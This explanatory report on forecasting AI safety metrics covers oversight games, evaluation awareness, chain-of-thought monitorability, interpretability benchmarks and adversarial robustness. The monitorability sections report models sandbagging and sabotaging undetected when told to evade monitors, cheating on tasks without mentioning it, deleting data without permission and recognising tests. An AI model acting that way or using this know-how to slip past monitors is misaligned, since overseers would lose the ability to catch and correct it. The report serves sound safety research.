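$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

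The paper relates these ratings to a model's general ability, for which it uses ratings from Chatbot Arena. A model with too little ability can't play at all, so its rating in the game is flat at first. It then rises in a straight line and finally levels off when the model can't play any better. On the straight part, let $m_G$ and $m_H$ be the slopes for overseer and system. If the overseer has general ability $g$ and the system is $\Delta$ points stronger, then

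$$E_H - E_G = d + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta$$

where $d$ is a constant that depends on how much the game favours the system. A wider gap $\Delta$ helps the system whenever $m_H$ is positive. If the gap stays constant while both models improve, the outcome depends on which slope is steeper.

In an invented game with $d = -300$ and a constant gap of 200 points, the slopes are 0.2 for the overseer and 0.8 for the system. If both models improve by 500 points, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 69% to 28%. If the slopes are swapped, the same improvement raises the overseer's chance from 82% to 96%.

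The four games in the study include both patterns:

| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only the overseer improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The system improves much faster | 10.0% |
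| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Mostly the overseer improves | 9.4% |

These success rates assume that oversight can proceed in stages, where each system that passes oversight then oversees a slightly stronger one. A judge who guesses at random in Debate is right half the time, so its success rate is less impressive than it looks. Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, so a good trend can start from a very poor level.

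Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, but they arose because stronger models wrote more programs that worked, and a flaw counted only if the program passed its tests. Stronger models weren't better at hiding flaws. The ratings should stop falling for this reason once nearly all the programs work, so a straight line through the present ratings could be too pessimistic. The models also behaved deceptively only because their prompts told them to, so the slopes may not apply to a system that hides its own aims.

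### Evaluation awareness in open models

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores hard to interpret and may increase with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it follows a power law in model size, and argued that this makes deceptive behaviour in larger models predictable.

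Researchers studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They checked how well the probe separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The distance between the best layer's score and 0.5 grew with model size.

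The evidence for the law within model families is weak, since it includes only two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of GPT-OSS. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models as anomalous, citing reports that they had been trained on benchmark data. Their appendix shows that awareness did not increase with size in the Qwen models.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test with more sizes per family, and found no sign that Qwen had memorised these particular prompts:

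| Family | Best probe score, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.025. The drop between the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models is therefore probably real, as is the decline in Gemma, but the difference between the last two Qwen scores could easily be due to chance. Manek's results don't directly contradict the first study, because that study used the newer Gemma 3 models, but they do show that the power law isn't general.

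A probe shows only that the information is present, and a model may not use it. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than guessing, despite its high probe score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found probe scores above 0.7 in all six newer open models it examined, so the information is at least widespread.

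Signs of awareness have increased between generations of leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest effort. Successive generations differ in training and reasoning effort as well as size, so a curve fitted to model size alone can't predict these changes.

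### How readable reasoning became less reliable

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this monitoring works. OpenAI measures it by recall, the share of misbehaving runs that a monitor catches.

In July 2025, researchers from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chain-of-thought monitoring might be fragile. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues later tested leading models in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models did well on both, although the test wasn't designed for models that try to evade monitoring.

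OpenAI also studied controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Low controllability is good for safety, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't hide much in it. Controllability rose somewhat with model size, but less so among larger models. It fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) and with more time to think. A forecaster who expected developers to keep increasing both could reasonably have predicted that monitorability would hold up.

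GPT-6 Astra broke this pattern in September 2026. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the news site Forkast, controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. It rose especially during reinforcement learning, a main part of post-training, whereas post-training had lowered it in previous models. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and that architectural changes aren't responsible.

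The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the danger is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

But Astra can do more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggest that the time horizon without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. This could explain how monitorability can look stable and then drop. Suppose the harmful tasks in a test take a person 30 minutes, and the longest task a model can do without written reasoning grows from 1 minute to 10 and then 100 over three generations. The first two models have to write out their plans, so the monitor catches them, but the third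 can leave its plan out. A trend through the first two scores would be flat. A forecaster could have anticipated the drop by extrapolating the time horizon instead, which passes 30 minutes about one and a half generations after the first model.

Even a model that writes at length may omit important information. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought.

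A loss of monitorability can also distort other safety scores. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. If a monitor catches a share $q$ of misaligned actions and the model takes them at rate $u$, the expected number of correct flags in $N$ tasks is

$$F = N\,u\,q$$

If the monitor had caught a fifth less of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the true improvement would be 42%. $q$ would have to drop by more than half to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely here, because many of these actions, such as deleting data without permission, are visible without any chain of thought. But for subtler behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance, a forecaster couldn't tell improvement from better concealment by counting flags.

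AISI had warned of such losses in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that oversight depends on properties of present systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text, and that methods for examining a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to compensate for their loss. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in internal activations will replace those that reason in text. Such a change would make past monitorability scores almost useless for prediction. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some losses could go unnoticed.

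### When small models predict large ones

Small models are a useful guide to larger ones when the same training recipe gives a regular pattern across a wide range of sizes and the larger model is still in the range where that pattern holds. Howe and colleagues' attack curves come closest to meeting these conditions. Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute across models, sizes and attacks, so a forecaster can extend those curves with some confidence for the same kind of model and attack. The effect of size on untrained models was too irregular to extrapolate.

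A forecaster can backtest across model sizes as well as dates. A line fitted to Manek's three smallest Qwen models rises by 0.11 per tenfold increase in size. It predicts a probe score of 0.92 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 0.73. A study that stopped at 3 billion parameters would not have revealed this failure.

A forecasting method that passes a backtest may still fail at the next model size, because a larger model may cross a boundary that none of the smaller ones reached. In the oversight games, a rating that has risen steadily may level off. With chain-of-thought monitoring, the model may become able to do the test's tasks without writing out its reasoning. Forecasters should therefore measure how close the newest model is to any boundary they can identify.

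A change in training recipe is harder to account for. The label-correcting method worked on small Qwen models but not on Claude Sonnet 4. Because the two cases differed in training, task and model size, this one trial can't show which difference was responsible.

### Reporting scores by generation

Developers usually publish the latest technique's score on the latest model. To separate the technique from scale, they would also have to test old techniques on new models and new techniques on old ones. For the invented score that gains 6 points a year and loses 2 per tenfold increase in compute, starting from 70, the full results would be:

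| Technique | Model of year 0 | Model of year 1 (5 times the compute) | Model of year 2 (25 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Year 1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Year 2 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The scores on the newest models alone, 70.0, 74.6 and 79.2, combine two effects. Each column shows the technique improving on one model, and each row shows that one version of the technique works less well as models grow. A forecaster can check whether both effects are steady with two extra tests a year, one of the old technique on the new model and one of the new technique on the old model. If the technique's gain is smaller on newer models, a single value of $b_0$ no longer works, and the forecaster should use the gain on the newest model and allow for it to keep shrinking.

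Real model generations differ in data, post-training and architecture as well as size, so the rows measure the combined effect of all four. To isolate the effect of size, a developer needs several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

A score for each generation is comparable only if the rest of the test stays the same. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards generally aren't directly comparable with its latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns some older models for comparison, but may use later versions of them than the ones it originally released. Each published score should therefore come with the following details:

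- the exact version of the model and its release date
- its size or training compute, if the developer discloses them
- the reasoning effort and the safeguards in use
- the version of the test, the attacker and the grader
- the previous generation's score on that same version of the test

For monitorability, the developer should also report how hard the tasks were and how many of them the model can complete without written reasoning. If that number rises while the monitor's recall stays high, recall may not stay high in the next generation of models.

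## When the metric itself is replaced

Publishing the test version with each score helps only while researchers keep using that test. Interpretability researchers have changed their main measure of progress several times since 2023, usually because they doubted that a better score meant a more useful technique. After each change, a forecaster has to start a new series or find a way to connect the new scores to the old ones.

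### From neuron scores to SAEBench

Most of the neuron descriptions that OpenAI tested in May 2023 scored poorly. Later that year, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary items often have a recognisable meaning. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check whether a dictionary contained the right ones. They instead compared autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given number of active items.

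A fault called feature absorption can improve this measure. Suppose a dictionary has one item for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but training can reduce the number of active items by also storing the first-letter information in the "short" item. The S item then activates on most words that start with S but misses a few for no visible reason. The score improves because fewer active items give an equally good reconstruction, but the S item is harder to interpret.

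Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a test version of *SAEBench*, a broader set of measures, on 10 December 2024, and version 1.0 followed in March 2025. The *SAEBench* paper (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures, including one for absorption, to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One of the eight is based on OpenAI's neuron score. It measures how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate an item, whereas OpenAI's score was a correlation, so the two can't be plotted on the same chart.

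Two of the measures were new:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The tester switches off the dictionary items most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one classifier per category. The tester switches off the items associated with one category. The score is the damage to that category's classifier minus the average damage to the others.

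The new measures changed which design looked best and reversed some trends. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active items. In the older designs, wider dictionaries reduced reconstruction error but did worse on absorption and SCR, so a forecaster would have predicted improvement from reconstruction error and decline from the other two.

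One finding reversed between the two versions. The oldest design had the least absorption in December and the most in March. Karvonen and colleagues had changed how they trained that design, and they believe the earlier result occurred because a large share of its items never activated. They publish the two sets of results as separate releases so that readers don't mistake the difference for a trend.

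### Tests on practical tasks

Most of these measures still describe the dictionary. Other researchers asked whether autoencoders help with tasks that people would want to do anyway.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users who want to cause harm. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's activations for about 4,000 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The team expected probes that relied on a few meaningful dictionary items to learn fewer accidental patterns than probes that used the raw activations, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

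The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single dictionary item couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 items did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes on the whole reconstructed activation also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed. The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used them to find and remove accidental patterns that might have misled the other probes.

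Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with questions such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how they picked the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then added autoencoder probes to the options and picked again. Adding them gave no advantage, even with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar test data. Some early successes disappeared when the researchers improved the ordinary methods. Autoencoder probes that combined information from all the words in a text won 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine words too.

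They also compared older and newer autoencoders. Reconstruction error had fallen steadily with newer designs, but the newer autoencoders' probes were marginally better at most on this task, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A commenter on the summary objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than an ordinary probe on such a test. The researchers used the same layer of the model for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept at that layer in a few clean features, whereas a probe can combine many weak signals. Another commenter thought this was unlikely to make much difference but agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unexpected concepts.

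Discovery needs a different kind of test. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind considers this a real test of understanding and lists extracting a hidden goal as one use of autoencoders. But it notes that the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

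### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. But other groups had reported similar failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, so the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. It published a fuller explanation that December.

According to that account, the team couldn't say what anyone could do with a reconstruction error that was lower but still above zero. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. Practical tasks then showed, as reconstruction error had not, that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to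 detect or change. For example, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the best method used a direction computed from a single pair of prompts.

The Google DeepMind team now starts from a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and chooses a "proxy task" that it can measure on current models. Success on a good proxy task should convince the researchers that they are closer to the goal. The team doesn't think lower reconstruction error meets that standard. It warns that proxy tasks suffer from the Goodhart effect too. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

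This approach may suit research, but it makes extrapolation harder. The team advises researchers to change a proxy task once it stops tracking the goal, and different projects need different tasks, so few tasks will produce a long series of measurements.

### Do task scores measure understanding?

Days after Google DeepMind's account, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder study, defended the aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that people who know why a safety technique works can better predict when it will stop working. He also disputes that the work lacks good measures. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests for now and should adopt stricter ones as methods improve. He expects researchers to find flaws in each test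 and considers replacing tests normal in a healthy field.

His evidence is a comparison of circuit sizes. The 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness. The comparison is only partly fair, because Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 study examined an existing model.

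Gao's approach gives a forecaster little to work with. If every method scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, and each move to a stricter test lowers the scores even while the methods improve. A commenter also doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind.

A method can also succeed at a task without explaining anything. Google DeepMind itself describes the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as control rather than interpretability. If researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives, they may abandon work that would later have led to understanding. One critic of the new approach argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, uses tasks as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research.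 Several steering directions completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so a team that optimised for fewer mentions could have stopped too early.

Google DeepMind's team concedes much of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. They can't rule out that full reverse-engineering will work with more time and investment, and they accept that, strictly speaking, they have given up on it. Their case against reconstruction error doesn't depend on that dispute, because Gao doesn't defend reconstruction error either. He wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is correct.

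### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench was supposed to measure sparse autoencoders better than reconstruction error does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench, tested whether it does.

He first ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single runs have to differ by about

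$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. Some measures were precise, while others were mostly noise:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one item, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one item, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 items switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
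| TPP, 50 items switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Precision isn't enough, so Chanin also followed autoencoders through training, assuming that scores on a good measure should improve along the way. SCR and TPP scores both got worse with 500 items switched off. SCR scores also got worse for two of the four autoencoders at the standard setting of 10 items.

The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so it was possible to calculate how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered them. Probing scores generally rose with dictionary quality, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 items switched off but −0.64 with 500. Even at its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

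There had been earlier warnings. Korznikov and colleagues had shown that partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as trained ones on several tests. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders for trained language models scored significantly higher than those for random models on most measures but not on TPP. They cautioned, however, against comparing TPP across models.

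The remaining measures were poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders, which developers usually need to do. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from chance variation. On nine of the 34, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Four of the seven successful measures tested reconstruction. The other three were two versions of probing on 113 datasets and one test of whether editing a fact leaves related facts unchanged. Researchers had therefore moved from a precise metric of doubtful relevance to several more relevant ones that can't detect small improvements. Forecasters who track the new metrics over time need larger gains or more repeated runs to see a trend.

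The audit also weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, which had come first on five measures, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, it leads on three of the remaining six. But Chanin tested the measures during training on only one language model, and artificial features may not behave like real concepts, so the audit provides stronger evidence that a measure is bad than that it is good.

### Alignment tests that ended

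Alignment tests have changed for more varied reasons. Anthropic replaced a saturated list of prompt injections, revised the attacker in its coding test, and stopped reporting full results for a misalignment suite that a new model recognised. A forecaster following these three tests would have seen near-perfect scores, suddenly worse results and missing data, respectively, none of which would have shown how safe the models were.

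### How to join two series

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. They price both baskets in the same period, then rescale the new index to match the old one in that period. If the old index is at 120 and the new one is at 100, they multiply every value of the new index by 1.2, so a later value of 105 becomes 126 on the combined series.

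A forecaster can do something similar by running the old and new metrics on the same systems. For safety scores, however, a single ratio is rarely enough. If all prices double, both baskets cost twice as much, but two safety tests may have different zero points and ceilings. The forecaster needs several systems of different quality to estimate both constants in

$$y_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta\,y_{\text{old}}$$

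Suppose three systems score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on an old test and 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 on its successor. The fitted link is $y_{\text{new}} = -0.60 + 1.5\,y_{\text{old}}$. If the old score was rising by 0.05 a year towards a threshold of 0.95, the newest system was three years away. The new score should rise by 0.075 a year, and the forecast then depends on how the forecaster converts the threshold:

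| Method | Threshold on the new test | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Use the fitted link | 0.825 | 3.0 |
| Subtract the difference at the newest system | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Use the ratio at the newest system, as in a price index | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Keep 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.7 |

If the link between the old and new metrics is a straight line, the forecast date doesn't change as long as the forecaster converts both the slope and the threshold. For bounded scores, fitting the link in logits often works better, as in Costa's comparison of the two versions of MMLU.

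In his audit, Chanin ran the old and new versions of probing on the same autoencoder, which provides a small overlap between the two metrics. With one dictionary item, the average score was 0.722 on the old version and 0.763 on the new one. With five items, it was 0.852 on the old and 0.800 on the new. Because the new score was higher in one setting and lower in the other, a forecaster needs a separate link between old and new scores for each setting. A single autoencoder also can't show whether these differences would be the same for a better one.

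Any link rests on assumptions that the overlap can test only in part:

- The relationship continues beyond the systems in the overlap. In the example, the old threshold of 0.95 is well above the best observed score of 0.80.
- The relationship holds for new designs. A link fitted to older autoencoders would have misjudged the Matryoshka design, which did slightly worse on reconstruction but better on most other measures.
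- Developers have optimised the two metrics to a similar degree. If the systems in the overlap were tuned to the old test, they will look worse on the new one until developers start tuning to that.
- The old threshold was worth keeping. If researchers dropped a metric because a high score didn't mean much, converting its threshold carries the same mistake into the new series.

A good link between scores on the old and new tests is easiest to find when the tests measure nearly the same thing. If the new test measures something importantly different, systems' scores will scatter widely around the fitted line. The forecaster should then derive a new threshold and start a new series, even if it has only a few points.

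Errors also accumulate across links. With $m$ independent links, each with a standard error of $\sigma_L$, the combined standard error is $\sigma_L\sqrt{m}$. Three links with standard errors of 2 points each give a combined error of about 3.5 points, or 0.7 years for a score that rises 5 points a year. Price indexes have this problem too, but statistical offices plan overlaps in advance. In AI research, the team that built a new test may never have run the old one, and a developer may have withdrawn the old models.

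### How long a metric lasts

A long-range forecast should allow for replacement from the start. If researchers are equally likely to replace a metric at any time, and metrics last $\mu$ years on average, the probability that one is still in use after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/\mu}$$

If metrics last two years on average, a metric survives five years with probability $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, and a forecaster would have to make an average of 2.5 links in that time. The chance of survival rises to 19% if the average life is three years, and to 50% if it is 7.2 years.

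The two-year average is an assumption, and the history of interpretability is too short to confirm it. Even if three metrics had lasted two years on average, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 0.8 to 9.7 years. The chance of a metric lasting five years could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 60%.

Assuming a constant chance of replacement is also unrealistic. PGR has kept its formula since 2023, but tests with a ceiling become less useful as scores approach it, so researchers are most likely to replace them near the forecast crossing date. A forecaster who expects a score to reach 0.95 in five years should say who will keep running the old test, and which result will count if nobody does.

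### Progress or failure?

Researchers can check whether progress on the old metric was real by running the new metric on the old systems. If the new scores also rise from the oldest system to the newest, the earlier progress was at least partly real. If they stay flat, the old metric was measuring something else. By this test, the fall in reconstruction error brought little progress in probing, since the newer designs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested did not beat the older ones by a reliable margin.

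A flat result on one task doesn't show that the technique has failed in general. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and Google DeepMind still recommends them for discovering unexpected concepts. The measure may also be flawed. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that when random networks score as well as trained ones on automatic descriptions, this mainly shows that the descriptions are still poor, and that they should improve as language models learn to write more specific ones.

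## How earlier forecasts of safety metrics turned out

Since 2018, researchers have used the same pictures and rules to measure how well image classifiers resist deliberate attacks. Metrics in other areas of safety have been replaced several times, so this is the longest series of comparable results available. The only dated, numerical forecast of a safety metric that anyone seems to have scored was for this metric, and progress fell short of the forecast.

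### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of the test pictures correctly, but an attacker who changes the pixels very slightly can make it wrong on every one. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within a fixed limit:

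$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The limit means no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can try every possible change, so a measured score is only an upper bound on $R$. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to design attacks for particular models, so that developers can't succeed with defences that only work against AutoAttack. Without these extra attacks, a defence from 2021 would have raised the record by almost 5 points, to 71.28%. A stronger attack cut its score to 64.20%, which was below the existing record.

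Counting only the lowest score that any attack has produced for each model, the record has moved as follows:

| Year of publication | Record robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 66.56% (no new record) | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.6 |

The leaderboard has no later entries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on it for this test, all from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 record holder first. Progress may have continued, since researchers may have lost interest in submitting models or moved on to jailbreaks of language models. A forecaster should therefore treat 2025 and 2026 as missing data rather than as two years without a gain.

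As robustness improved, accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 87.14% for the 2018 model to 93.68% for the 2024 model. Robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy, though. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models averaged 5.9 points lower on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier.

With hindsight, we can check what simple curves would have predicted. The table treats each record as one reading for its year and uses 90% as the threshold:

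| Records used | Curve | Forecast for 2024 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Straight line | 111% | 2022 |
| 2018–2021 | Straight line | 92% | 2024 |
| 2018–2020 | Gains shrink by the same proportion every year | 70% | Never |
| 2020–2022 | Straight line | 67% | About 2090 |

The actual figure for 2024 was 73.7%. Both lines that include the rapid early gains were far too high. The curve with shrinking gains came closest, but it levels off at 70.3%, which researchers passed in 2023. A forecaster who updated the line after the flat years would have moved the crossing date more than six decades later, just before progress resumed.

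### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, one of which was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind had to predict the best published score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, and the platform paid them according to their accuracy. These were the results for the first date:

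| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Progress was faster than forecast on all three capability benchmarks and slower than forecast on the safety benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

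The robustness forecast missed by less than the mathematics forecast, but it predicted a gain of 3.8 points by June 2022 and there was none. The best result was still the 66.6% from March 2021, five months before the forecasters began, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. The field reached the predicted level during 2023.

The contrast with capabilities is real but rests on four benchmarks. If exactly one of them was going to fall short of its forecast, and chance decided which, it would be the safety benchmark one time in four. The mathematics result also depended on lucky timing. A model called Minerva set the 50.3% record on the day the forecasts came due, and the previous record was about 7%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

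The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because each benchmark had a prize pool of \$5,000 for all four years, or about \$80 per participant. One participant later recalled that the platform limited how wide a distribution could be, which would have made some intervals too narrow. Forecasters could also use any method, including expert opinion and guesses about coming breakthroughs, so the contest doesn't test trend extrapolation alone.

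Another crowd forecast, Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), concerns a broader kind of attack. The median answer of 78 forecasters was 21 September 2026. That date has passed, but the forecasters put a 50% chance on a later date and about 17% on a date after 2030.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Three years after Steinhardt's contest began, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used the same test to ask how far robustness could rise at all. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They used adversarial training, with pictures that an attack had already altered. Their main scaling law is

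$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. $E'$ is a floor, much like the one in the law for sparse autoencoders, and both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited compute. They estimated that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

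Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used a little over $10^{21}$ calculations, so the estimated requirement is almost a billion times as much, or 30 doublings. If this compute doubled every 6 to 10 months, as it has for frontier models, the crossing would come between 2039 and 2049. Nobody has a reason to use that much compute to label small pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures. A better algorithm would change the constants in the scaling law, which would change the forecast date.

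The scaling law predicted well close to the data it was fitted to. It predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic images that the team had left out of the fit. The team also used its scaling laws to choose better combinations of model size and data. One resulting model beat the previous record by almost one percentage point with less than a third of the parameters, and a larger one set the 73.71% record. The $10^{30}$ estimate, however, lies nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run.

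The ceiling also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas, one of which had no floor on the loss. For one set of artificial pictures, the other two predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63 at $10^{25}$ calculations, with floors of 0.56 and 0.55. The formula without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50 for the same amount of computation, which is lower than either floor.

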